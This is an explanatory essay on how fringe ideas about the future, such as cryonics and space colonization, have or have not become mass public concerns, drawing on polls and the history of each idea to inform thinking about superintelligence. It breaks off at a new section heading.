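# How Often Fringe Ideas About the Future Become Mass Public Concerns, and What That Implies for Superintelligence

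## What counts as a mass concern and how it is measured

A fringe idea about the future is one that a small group holds and most experts, officials and voters ignore or reject. Some of these ideas stay on the fringe for decades. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, has been there since the 1960s. Others become part of ordinary politics, as global warming did after starting as a calculation in a scientific journal. Worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, also started on the fringe, and people who want governments to control such systems disagree about whether the public will ever care enough to matter. Some evidence comes from how many earlier fringe ideas about the future came to worry the general public, and how long that took.

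The time runs from when someone first publishes the idea in a recognisable form to when the idea reaches a named level of public attention. Defining that level takes more care, because "the public is worried" can mean several different things.

### Four levels of concern

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, astronomers have warned that a giant solar storm could disable the power grid. A polling firm interviews every adult, first asking an open question about the country's problems and only then mentioning the storm. The last column below gives the invented results.

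| Level | What it records | Typical evidence | Solar storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The share of people who say they have heard of the idea | "Have you heard or read about this?" | 90% |
| Prompted concern | The share who say they are worried when a pollster names the danger | "How worried are you about this?" | 70% |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks when people say what matters most to them | "What is the most important problem facing the country?", or a forced choice among issues | 5% |
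| Political pressure | Votes, protest, donations or lobbying that make officials pay a price for ignoring the issue | Changed votes, marches, letters, money | 1% |

A newspaper could truthfully report both that 70 percent of the country fears the storm and that 95 percent think something else matters more. If the 50 people who named the storm unprompted are among the 700 who said they were worried, then the other 650 are worried about it but more worried about something else, such as prices, crime or hospitals. A legislator who looked only at the 70 percent would expect trouble at the next election, though only ten people would cause it.

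Real polls show gaps of this size. *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day* (Bowman 1996) collects American surveys from the mid-1990s. In May 1994, 47 percent of respondents called pollution a very serious threat to people like themselves, and another 39 percent called it moderately serious. Yet when CBS News and the *New York Times* asked an open question about the most important problem ten times between January 1994 and January 1995, the environment reached 1 percent in only one poll. Another pollster asked 1994 voters which two or three issues had mattered to their choice, and 6 percent mentioned the environment. Of those who did not, only 8 percent said enough had already been done, while 35 percent said other issues were more urgent.

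Bowman read the 47 percent as little more than a sign that many people do not like pollution. In 1994, 77 percent called crime a very serious threat, and 60 percent said the same of drunken drivers. A figure for prompted concern therefore means little until it is compared with answers to the same question about other dangers.

The levels can move in opposite directions. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article in the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, followed American polls up to 1977. After 1970, pollution largely disappeared from the problems that people volunteered. But when Harris interviewers asked about air pollution by name, the share who called it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in late 1976. A historian could therefore conclude that concern had fallen or risen, depending on whether they used the open or the prompted question.

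Both kinds of question measure concern imperfectly. Open questions capture little beyond the largest issues. *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) cites surveys that let people name as many issues as they liked, and the average respondent could name no more than four or five. An issue with low salience can therefore still worry people a good deal. Answers to prompted questions shift with wording and with the political mood. Bowman cites a question about protecting the environment even if it meant losing local jobs. The public split 45 to 45 on it in September 1992, but six months later, after an election, 60 percent agreed. Bowman doubted that anyone had changed their mind about the environment.

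Another problem is that polls exist only when somebody pays for them. *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) found six national polls with questions about AIDS in 1983, none in 1984 and thirteen in 1985, by which time the disease was major news. There are probably even fewer polls from the early years of a fringe idea, so researchers have to work from traces of behaviour. *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?* (Goss and Lacombe, 2023) studied American gun control through 5,179 letters to the editors of four newspapers from 1930 to 2019. Letters come from unusually engaged people, so they are better evidence of political pressure than of what the average adult thinks.

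Much of the confusion in arguments about public concern comes from the word "breakthrough", which means the point at which an idea reaches a stated level of awareness, prompted concern, salience or political pressure. No natural line divides fringe ideas from mass ones, so a claim that an idea "broke through" is very vague unless the speaker names the level.

### How public problems rise and fall

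The best-known account of how attention moves comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to a domestic problem usually follows an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events, or some other cause, bring sudden public alarm, along with great confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
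3. People gradually learn what a fix would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by large groups, many of whom benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others suppress a thought that threatens them, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually causing alarm of its own.
5. The problem passes into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the alarm produced mostly survive, so the problem still gets more attention and effort than it did before its discovery.

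Downs thought only some problems follow this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. A predicted catastrophe is an extreme case of the first condition, since nobody is suffering from it yet. But it fits the start of the cycle badly, because Downs held that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, and that cannot be true of a disaster that has not happened. His account applies to ideas about the future mainly in its expectation that salience will come in short bursts, often set off by events, and will fade before anyone has solved the problem.

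Downs relied on impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Public works had 53 percent of its changes in the 1930s, and the environment had 67 percent in the 1970s. Downs was also right that problems do not fall back to where they started. In five areas, including defence and transport, activity after the peak decade averaged 66 percent more than before it. Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, public salience and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four more, government activity peaked a decade later. Decades are a coarse unit and a new agency is only a rough sign of attention,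 but the order of events suggests that surges in public concern lead to institutions that outlast them. Peters and Hogwood made an exception for crises such as wars, which hold attention for as long as they last.

Downs's own example, the environment, has given his account the most trouble. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reviewed national trend data and found that public support for environmental protection had persisted for two decades and had recently risen substantially. Downs wrote of "public interest" without saying whether he meant salience, prompted concern or general support, and much of the conflict disappears when these are separated. Salience collapsed after 1970, as he expected, and was still close to zero in Bowman's polls a quarter of a century later, while prompted concern and general support held up or grew.

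Some issues do stay salient, and his account has more trouble explaining them. Goss and Lacombe found that gun control, which used to draw attention after a notorious shooting and then fade, has become a lasting public issue. They attribute the change to the combination of repeated threats, from mass shootings and from efforts to loosen gun laws, and growing hostility between the parties. Rogers and colleagues found a different mechanism in the coverage of AIDS. Journalists drop a story when they have nothing new to report, but AIDS kept producing new stories about children, civil rights or medical research, and when coverage of one declined, another replaced it.

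Downs mentioned only in passing that new issues push out old ones. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) made that competition central to their account in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They argued that problems compete for scarce public attention in "public arenas", such as the news media, each with a limited "carrying capacity". Success in one arena makes success in others more likely, but a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. According to Zhu, an American network newscast around 1990 had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for seven or eight. Hilgartner and Bosk also argued that once people have dealt with the problems that affect them directly, they may have little "surplus compassion" left for others. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the result as a hierarchy in which a few problems become famous, professionals and activists keep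 a larger number alive, and most stay on the margins.

On this view a fringe idea can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. It may simply have arrived in the same month as a recession. Zhu put the competition into an equation, which for one issue and one rival reads:

change in P = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

Here P is the share of the public most concerned about the issue, Q is the share most concerned about the rival, and M and N are the amounts of recent news coverage of the issue and the rival. The constants b and c are estimated from the data. The first product represents people who switch from the rival to the issue because of news coverage, and the second represents people who switch the other way. An obscure idea has few followers to lose and could gain nearly everyone else, but it gains no one while M is zero. A popular issue loses followers whenever the news turns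 to the rival.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, from June 1990 to April 1991. The issues competed, but Zhu also found one-way attraction between some of them, so one issue's gain is not always another's loss. Rogers and colleagues questioned more generally how any issue could dominate the news for years if competition is so fierce. Maratea (2008), in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, found that blogs added capacity and gave outsiders more of a voice, but that bloggers still faced the same contest for mainstream coverage.

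Neither Downs nor Hilgartner and Bosk explain when attention turns into government action. The political scientist John Kingdon took up that question in 1984, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework as three largely independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, solutions that specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens and allows someone to join the three. Kingdon calls the people who invest time and energy in doing this "policy entrepreneurs". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress how rarely they succeed. Most windows close before anyone has used them, and because attention moves on quickly, advocates may need a solution ready before the public cares about the problem. This is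 fairly encouraging for a small group with an unpopular idea, since years of obscure preparation may bring results within a few weeks once a window opens.

The framework explains policy windows after the fact better than it predicts them. DeLeo and colleagues concede that researchers have often failed to define and measure its main concepts consistently. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews further objections, including that Kingdon said little about why many issues reach the agenda without producing a law, and that he did not treat public opinion and the media as systematic forces. A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem, does not automatically open a window. Signé cites Birkland's 1998 finding that much depends on whether the public is already interested, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups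 are ready to act. Signé also describes work by Schiff (2024) in which public discussion of AI on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when the discussion concerned economics, but not when it concerned ethics.

### Base rates and the choice of cases

These accounts describe how attention moves among problems that already have sponsors. They give no figure for how many fringe ideas reach the general public, which can only be determined by counting.

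A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, which is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable. Suppose a publisher has brought out 200 first novels and 10 of them sold more than 20,000 copies. The base rate for the next first novel is 5 percent. An editor who has just read the manuscript will want to put its chances higher, and may be right. But forecasters tend to start from 5 percent and adjust only as far as the evidence about that particular book justifies, because people who know one case well easily notice whatever makes success plausible, while the past record already includes the effect of obstacles that nobody thought to list.

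The weak point of a base rate is the choice of reference class. Sales of a television presenter's first novel could be estimated from all first novels or only from those by television presenters, which may sell far better, and the choice can't be made by arithmetic. The choice is harder for ideas about the future. Superintelligence could be classed with predictions of technological disaster, warnings by scientists, or the enthusiasms of small technical subcultures, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from each. The outcome must also be defined. The public can be aware of an idea that isn't salient to them, so a single list of cases may yield a different base rate for each level of concern.

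The comparison with superintelligence rests on five ideas: cryonics, space colonization, runaway nanotechnology (the fear that tiny self-copying machines could consume the living world), nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war) and climate change. Each concerns a large change that was outside ordinary experience when its first advocates described it. Each has a datable early statement and a long enough record of polls, press coverage or organised activity to show when attention peaked. The five also differ in how well they succeeded, because a list of successes alone could not show what set them apart. But they are not a random sample of enthusiasts' ideas about the future, and an idea that left no record could not have been included.

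Cryonics and space colonization are hopes, whereas the other three ideas are dangers, which makes any rate computed across all five harder to interpret. People do not usually worry about a hope, so for these two the nearest equivalent of prompted concern is the share who say, when polled, that they favour the idea or want it for themselves.

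## Cryonics: sixty years without a mass following

Cryonics starts from a doubt that death is final when doctors declare it. They pronounce people dead when they can no longer restart the heart and lungs, but much of the brain's structure survives for a while after that. If memory and personality depend on this structure, and cold can preserve it, later medicine might repair the damage and revive the person. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) argues that the procedure has a small but real chance of working. The argument relies partly on robots small enough to repair individual cells, which nobody can build yet.

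The freezing itself is already possible. Ideally, a team is waiting when the patient's heart stops. The team restarts the circulation, cools the body to just above freezing and pumps in a medical antifreeze, so that the tissue sets like glass and forms little ice. The body then goes into liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where it can stay as long as somebody keeps topping up the nitrogen.

### From Ettinger's book to today's providers

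Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, set out the idea of cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality*. He printed the book privately in 1962, and a commercial publisher released it in 1964. The Cryonics Society of California carried out the first preservation in 1967, freezing James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona and one of the two main American providers, still stores his body.

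Many of those frozen after him were less lucky. The California society kept bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and nine of them thawed during the 1970s after its president, Robert Nelson, ran short of money for liquid nitrogen. Relatives sued, and a jury found against him in 1981. The case exposed a financial weakness in cryonics, since a frozen person depends on an organisation staying solvent for perhaps centuries. Alcor now keeps the money for long-term storage in a separate trust, which held $17.3 million in 2022 according to *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival*.

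Growth since then has been steady but very small. Alcor had 50 members in 1985, according to a history on doc.surf, and preserved its third patient that year. It reported 1,287 members and 175 patients at the end of 2019, and 1,397 members and 189 patients two years later. The Cryonics Institute (2024) in Michigan, the other large American provider, reported 2,255 members and 264 patients in December 2024. A more recent tally on CryoComparisons lists 248 patients at Alcor, 268 at the Cryonics Institute and 20 at Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company founded in 2020, for a total of 536, or about nine a year since Bedford.

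The same tally gives the three providers about 4,200 living members. This figure is less reliable, because Alcor counts only people who have completed the legal and financial arrangements and warns that other organisations' totals can mislead. Estimates of how many people have been preserved worldwide also vary. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) gives a total of only about 250 since the 1960s, while *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) gives about 400. Different ways of counting probably explain much of the gap, since Alcor added only 14 patients in the last two of the four years between these estimates.

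### Hearing of it and wanting it

Saul Kent, who funded cryonics research for decades, believed the idea had "received more publicity with less results than any idea in history". Surveys provide some evidence for this view.

Gillett and colleagues recruited 1,478 American adults through the classified advertising site Craigslist in July 2020, described cryonics to them, and asked whether they had heard of it and had signed up. Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, 2026) put similar questions to a small Swiss sample and cited a German survey from 2014. Waite and Spencer (*The promise of scientific immortality*, 2022) commissioned a YouGov poll in Britain that asked whether people agreed with the statement "I would like to be cryogenically frozen after my death". The stated purpose of the freezing was revival centuries later.

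| Country and year of survey | Adults asked | Had heard of cryonics | Interested or in favour for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | 1,000 | 47% | 22% |
| United States, 2020 | 1,478 | 75% | 20% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | 5,153 | Not asked | 13% |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 249 | 53% | 20% |

The American and Swiss figures deserve some suspicion. People connected with cryonics providers ran both surveys, and both opened with a fairly flattering description of the procedure. The American sample was also young and poor, and the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which may have attracted curious people. The British result comes from an independent and much larger sample, and it matches a 2018 YouGov poll in which 13 percent of people, told to ignore the cost, said they would be frozen.

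Even the 13 percent figure is a poor guide to what people will do. In the American survey, 6 percent said they intended to be preserved, but 81 percent of those had taken no step towards it. Six percent of American adults would be about 15 million people, whereas Gillett and colleagues estimate that about 3,100 people have arrangements in place.

There is almost nothing to measure above this level. In a separate study in March 2021, YouGov asked British people what they wanted to happen to their bodies after death. *How many Britons have thought about their funeral?* reports that 45 percent chose cremation, 15 percent burial and 13 percent donation to research, and the summary does not mention freezing. An idea this marginal when people are asked about their own bodies has no chance of registering when they are asked about the most important problem facing the country.

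Cryonicists have tried to organise politically, mostly in self-defence. British Columbia had banned the sale of cryonics by 1991, when Alcor's magazine Cryonics (1991) described the movement's lobby as "alive and dormant". On the four levels, cryonics has wide awareness, interest from between an eighth and a fifth of adults when pollsters ask about it, no visible salience and negligible political pressure.

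### The dispute with cryobiologists

Cryobiologists study what cold does to living tissue, and they can freeze sperm, embryos and blood cells and thaw them alive. Cryonicists needed these scientists more than any others, and by the 1980s the two groups were barely on speaking terms. Mike Darwin, a former president of Alcor, wrote the fullest account of how this happened, *Cold War* (1991). In it he calls himself one of the conflict's "generals" and warns readers about his prejudices. His account relies partly on documents and partly on hearsay.

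Relations between cryonicists and cryobiologists were fairly good at first. When New York cryonicists froze Steven Mandel at short notice in July 1968, they telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave them practical advice but later became one of their sternest critics. Five cryobiologists still sat on a cryonics advisory council in March 1969, but within about a year, Darwin writes, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign. One of the five, Armand Karow, had taken cryonicists' money for research on freezing rat hearts. He told Darwin that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of the association.

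Darwin's most serious charge is that Harold Meryman, as president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened the company that made storage vessels for whole bodies with a boycott and the loss of its membership and advertising. The company stopped supplying cryonicists, who then had no reliable commercial source for nearly a decade, and the Cryonics Institute began to build its own vessels. Darwin's only source for all this is one manager at the company, whom he does not name. The evidence is better for a letter of April 1980 in which another cryobiologist, Maxim Persidsky, urged California's funeral regulator to investigate what he called a "cult" and stop its activities. Cryonicists obtained the letter ten years later under the state's freedom of information law.

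At the society's annual meeting in June 1981, Darwin showed slides of a preservation to about 15 people. A sympathetic cryobiologist told him that the officers felt invaded and were worried about what the press would make of it. That September Meryman drafted a policy on "cadaver freezing", and in October the society refused membership to a research group led by the cryonicist Jerry Leaf.

ciphergoth (2010), in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, collected the successive drafts of the policy from Alcor's website. Meryman wrote that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on being frozen "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". A revision by David Pegg in March 1982 called the business "at worst an act of fraud". In April Darwin threatened legal action over the word. The final statement left it out and described freezing the dead as "an act of faith,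 not science".

About 46 percent of the society's roughly 395 members voted by post. Of those, 93 percent backed the statement and 92 percent backed new bylaws. The new bylaws let the board, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted freezing dead people "in the anticipation of their reanimation". The clause still stands in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), so the evidence for it does not depend on cryonicists' word. The board also policed its journal. According to minutes that Darwin quotes, it voted in 1985, ten to none with one abstention, to keep out two abstracts by cryonicists about cooling dogs, which had nothing to do with freezing the dead, on the grounds that printing them would harm the society.

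Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning efforts by established scientists to mark a rival group as outside science. The cryobiologists had understandable reasons for it. People confused the two fields, and cryonicists were charging for something nobody could show to work. Peter Mazur, a director of the society, told its lawyers that any association with cryonics would damage careers in a legitimate field. Muehlhauser adds that cryonicists had courted a popular audience before they did much science, which irritated researchers whose work got less attention.

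Darwin thought the hostility had slowed the growth of cryonics and that lives had been lost as a result. Muehlhauser, who drew on his account, was very unsure that it had made much difference. The society removed the clause in December 2017, which provides a rough test. In its new statement, the society still called preservation "an act of speculation or hope, not science", but Alcor's magazine, Cryonics (2018), announced that the society was no longer openly hostile. Alcor's membership then grew by only about 4 percent a year between 2019 and 2021. However, thirty-five years of official hostility could have lasting effects, and two years that include a pandemic are a poor sample.

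### Why so few people sign up

A reader quoted Kent in Cryonics (1998) as saying that cryonics had not grown "because nobody thinks it will work". In the 2018 YouGov poll, 70 percent of Britons thought that none of the people frozen so far would ever be revived. Among those who expected some revivals, 48 percent were willing to be frozen themselves, compared with 13 percent nationally. Some of that gap may come from wishful thinking, since people who like the idea have a motive to believe it will work.

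Doubt is reasonable. Nobody has revived a frozen person, and Holger Reinsch, a refrigeration scientist whom Fortune (2024) interviewed, considered the prospect remote. Doctors were less dismissive in a survey cited by the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), an advocacy group's news page. Their median estimate for eventual revival was 25 percent, and patients accept treatments with worse odds. Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation for cryonics' small following, because about half of the Britons who expected revivals still did not want to be frozen.

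Cost is only part of why so few people sign up. Gillett and colleagues give a typical range of $25,000 to $300,000, and 39 percent of their respondents said they had not signed up because it was too expensive. But 40 percent guessed a price below $25,000, so many people were not reacting to the real price. Customers can also pay through life insurance. Even when YouGov removed the price from its question, seven in eight people did not say yes. Money and paperwork matter more for the few who are already keen. The Cryonics Society describes a survey, drawn largely from online cryonics communities, in which only about 55 percent of respondents had fully signed up.

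Families stop some of the others from signing up. Darwin kept a log from 1978 to 1986 of men whose wives or girlfriends had prevented or reversed their involvement. He recorded only conflicts he knew of directly, so the log shows that this happens but not how often. The American survey suggests a milder form of the same problem. The most common worry, at 45 percent, was waking up without loved ones, and 29 percent said they would be much more likely to sign up if their loved ones did too.

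Many people also do not want to live forever. Waite and Spencer asked whether people would like to if scientists could engineer it, which set aside both freezing and doubts about feasibility. Sixty percent said no and 19 percent said yes. On freezing itself, 55 percent strongly disagreed. Religion accounts for only part of this, because people who were certain there is no afterlife were nearly as opposed as those who were certain there is one. The dislike seldom turns into hostility, though, and only 4 percent of the Americans thought cryonics should be illegal.

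These reasons affect whether someone wants to be frozen, but they don't explain why the minority who like the idea have never made it a public issue. A more likely reason is that cryonics harms no one who ignores it. A person who never thinks about it will die as they expected to, and a neighbour's decision to be frozen doesn't affect them, so there is nobody to blame and nothing for a government to prevent.

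News coverage therefore has little to build on. In 2016 a British judge allowed a dying 14-year-old girl to be frozen after her death, and reporters and would-be customers contacted the Cryonics Institute in large numbers, according to a summary from Stanford Law School. The institute gained some members, but no wider movement followed. When Gillett and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 why they had not signed up, the most common answer, at 49 percent, was that they had "never thought about it until now".

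## Space colonization: wide fascination and little demand

Most mainstream scientists kept their distance from cryonics. Space colonization, the other hope among the five cases, had a Princeton physicist as its main advocate, money from NASA and friendly hearings in Congress. Expert hostility therefore cannot explain why it never became a popular cause.

People had written about cities in space for decades. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky imagined dwellings in orbit for millions of people, and in 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal described inhabited spheres circling the Sun. The version that reached the public began in 1969, when the particle physicist Gerard O'Neill asked his best first-year students whether a planet's surface was "the right place for an expanding technological civilization". Their calculations suggested that colonies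 in open space were feasible. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of the American pro-space movement, reports that journals repeatedly rejected O'Neill's article as too far-fetched. *Physics Today* published it in September 1974, four months after a small conference at Princeton had put the idea on the front page of the *New York Times*.

### How the colonies would work

O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, proposed pairs of hollow cylinders with people living on the inside surface. Spin would take the place of gravity. In a cylinder of radius r that turns once every T seconds, a person standing on the inner wall feels

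acceleration = 4π²r / T²

The largest design had a radius of 3,200 metres and turned once every 114 seconds, which would produce artificial gravity of 9.7 metres per second squared, almost the same as gravity on Earth. Mirrors would reflect sunlight through long windows, and tilting the mirrors would produce day and night.

The first colony would be much smaller, with 10,000 people and a mass of 500,000 tons. Rockets could not affordably lift that much from Earth, so O'Neill planned to take 98 percent of it from the Moon. Because the Moon's gravity is weaker, launching a kilogram from there to the building site needs less than 5 percent as much energy as launching it from Earth. An electromagnetic track on the lunar surface, later known as a mass driver, would throw nine kilograms of material into space every second. At the building site, 2,000 workers would turn it into metal, glass and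 oxygen. O'Neill favoured a site at L4 or L5, two points on the Moon's orbit where an object stays roughly in place relative to the Earth and the Moon.

O'Neill put the cost of the colony at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than Apollo, and thought it could be ready by 1988. His estimate depended heavily on cheap rockets. It included $8.5 billion for carrying cargo from Earth to the site, at $425 a pound. He based that price on engines NASA was developing for the Space Shuttle, which ended up costing many times more than its designers had promised. At ten times O'Neill's price, carrying the cargo alone would have cost more than twice as much as Apollo.

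O'Neill at first expected the colony to pay for itself by making parts for the next one. After the oil crisis, O'Neill (1976) proposed in *Space Colonies* that the colonists build a more attractive product, satellites that would collect solar power and supply it to Earth.

### Publicity without funding

The timing helped him. *The Limits to Growth*, a much-discussed 1972 study, had argued that a finite planet could not support continued growth, and O'Neill offered a way round the limits that also moved heavy industry away from the biosphere. This won over some environmentalists, including Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. *Newsweek*, *National Geographic*, *Harper's* and *Smithsonian* all carried articles in 1975 and 1976. McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, adds television appearances with Johnny Carson and Merv Griffin, and a prize for the best science book of 1977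 for O'Neill's *The High Frontier*. McCray calls people like O'Neill "visioneers", because they combined a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering. (Another of his examples is O'Neill's research assistant Eric Drexler, who later promoted nanotechnology.)

The idea reached the mass media less than five years after O'Neill's 1969 seminar, but about half a century after Tsiolkovsky wrote about it.

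NASA's Ames Research Center hosted summer studies of the proposal in 1975, 1976 and 1977. Participants in the first study found no insurmountable obstacle to living in space, but they estimated the cost at $100 billion, about three times O'Neill's figure. O'Neill testified to a House subcommittee in July 1975 and to a Senate subcommittee in January 1976. The astronomer Carl Sagan told the House that the engineering seemed well worked out and the idea practical.

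Congress showed some interest in space colonies but would not fund them. A House resolution of December 1977, which mentioned self-sustaining communities in space, never left committee. A Senate bill to fund a study passed the committees that authorise spending, but the committees that appropriate the money refused to provide it. In the same year the television programme *60 Minutes* covered O'Neill and his followers, and Senator William Proxmire responded, "Not one cent for this nutty fantasy." Thomas Heppenheimer, an engineer who had worked on the colony studies, thought the attack had hurt O'Neill's chances of getting more NASA money.

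Proxmire probably only hastened a decline that had other causes. The Carter administration had taken office in January 1977 with little interest in space, and in October 1978 the White House ruled out any new project on the scale of Apollo. According to Michaud, NASA ended its support for private research on space manufacturing in September 1979. But the Space Studies Institute, which O'Neill had founded in 1977 to raise private money, reported in its *SSI Newsletters* (1980) that NASA funding for the mass driver had risen to $250,000 by March 1980.

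Other critics disliked the whole idea. The writer Lewis Mumford called space colonies "technological disguises for infantile fantasies", and many of Brand's readers, who preferred small-scale technology, were horrified by the proposal. But O'Neill never faced anything like the organised exclusion that cryonicists faced. His institute's advisory board included the physicist Freeman Dyson and two former heads of NASA, but he still could not get a programme started.

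### The L5 Society and the Moon Treaty

O'Neill's most determined followers were in Tucson, Arizona, where Keith and Carolyn Henson founded the L5 Society in August 1975. They intended to disband it at a mass meeting in a space colony. It had 126 members that November and about 4,000 in early 1980, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. Michaud puts membership at about 9,500 in 1984, but McCray writes that it never went much above 5,000. Dozens of pro-space groups together claimed about 40,000 members in 1980, or roughly one American adult in 4,000.

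In 1979 the L5 Society opposed the Moon Treaty, a United Nations agreement that called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". Countries that joined would have to negotiate a system for sharing the benefits of lunar mining once mining was about to become feasible. The society feared that no company would invest while the rules were unwritten, and O'Neill's colonies depended on lunar material. Carolyn Henson contacted Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lobbyist, who told her that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the treaty.

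Ratiner presented the society's case to a House subcommittee that September (*Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, 1979). He also drafted a letter for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In November two of the committee's senior members, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to the Secretary of State urging the United States not to sign. American diplomats voted for the treaty at the UN at about the same time, but the State Department then suspended action on signing it. At Senate hearings the following July, the department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, said that the department had no position and that he expected no decision until the next year (U.S. Senate, *The Moon Treaty*, 1980). The United States has never signed the treaty.

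*Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), an article in the society's magazine, L5 News, said that anyone in Washington would give L5 members "all the credit" for the delay. Ratiner's office supplied the article.

Michaud was less impressed, and concluded that members of Congress opposed the Moon Treaty mainly because of seabed mining. Ratiner had already been lobbying against similar rules for mining the deep seabed, which diplomats were negotiating as part of the Law of the Sea treaty. Michaud quoted Heppenheimer's remark that L5 was "the tail on a very large dog". The Senate record fits this view. Owen described the main argument against the treaty as a fear that "common heritage" had acquired a fixed meaning in the seabed talks, and a representative of the American Mining Congress testified. Aerospace companies bought advertisements against the treaty, while its supporters were few and poorly organised.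 NASA's administrator described his own attitude as "massive indifference".

Fukushima (2026) argues that the major space powers declined to ratify the treaty because its terms did not fully reflect their national interests. The Soviet Union never joined, even though it had no L5 Society lobbying against the treaty.

The society more plausibly affected the timing. Carolyn Henson brought the treaty to Ratiner, and *Time* described the aerospace companies as echoing L5's doubts. The campaign may well have kept President Carter from signing the treaty in 1980. But a signature would not have bound the country until the Senate agreed, and a 1981 trade report reproduced by the National Space Society indicates that the Reagan administration did not plan to submit the treaty. The campaign therefore probably made little difference to whether the United States ended up bound by it.

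The society's next campaign supports this reading. In January 1980 Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites, which L5 members saw as the best economic case for colonies. The society again used Ratiner, and also organised 500 to 700 volunteers to telephone others, who would then call or write to Washington. Two committees approved the money, but a House appropriations subcommittee rejected it. According to an engineer who had analysed the satellites, the major energy companies and the supporters of fusion power both opposed them. L5 put at least as much effort into this campaign as into the first, but it no longer had powerful allies. Its task was also harder, because a new programme needs money every year, while opponents of a treaty need only delay it.

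### What the public wanted

Americans have generally liked space flight but been less willing to pay for it. Launius (2003), in *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in one poll taken around the first landing. When the General Social Survey began asking about government spending in 1973, more than half said the country spent too much on space exploration. Support grew once the Shuttle was flying. In a Harris survey of May 1981, cited in Michaud's chapter on polls (available online from the National Space Society), 63 percent thought it worthwhile to spend several billion dollars on the Shuttle over ten years. In 1984, 45 percent were interested in riding in it. Gallup found support in 2004 for a new exploration programme, provided that it did not cost too much, but the Space Foundation,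 which promotes the space industry, paid for that poll.

These questions concerned space flight in general, but the Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,329 American adults about settlement itself. About a third expected people to build colonies on other planets within 50 years, and 65 percent did not, almost the same as in 2018. People can expect a colony without wanting one, so Pew's questions about NASA's work are a better measure of demand. Sixty percent of respondents called monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth a top priority. Only 12 percent said the same of sending people to the Moon, and 11 percent of sending them to Mars. These low figures are more striking because respondents rated each task separately and could have called all of them top priorities.

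Pew's 2018 survey found a similar order of priorities. Nature World News (2018) reported that 18 percent of respondents gave top priority to sending people to Mars and 13 percent to sending them to the Moon. Far more thought the missions unimportant or opposed them, at 37 percent for Mars and 44 percent for the Moon.

| Level | Space colonization in the United States |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Probably very high, judging by the media coverage, though these polls did not measure it |
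| Prompted support | Broad goodwill towards space flight, but only about one adult in eight calls a crewed Moon or Mars mission a top priority for NASA |
| Salience | Negligible, since such missions rank near the bottom even among NASA's own tasks |
| Political pressure | A few thousand organised enthusiasts, effective mainly when stronger interests shared their aim |

### Wealthy backers and rival states

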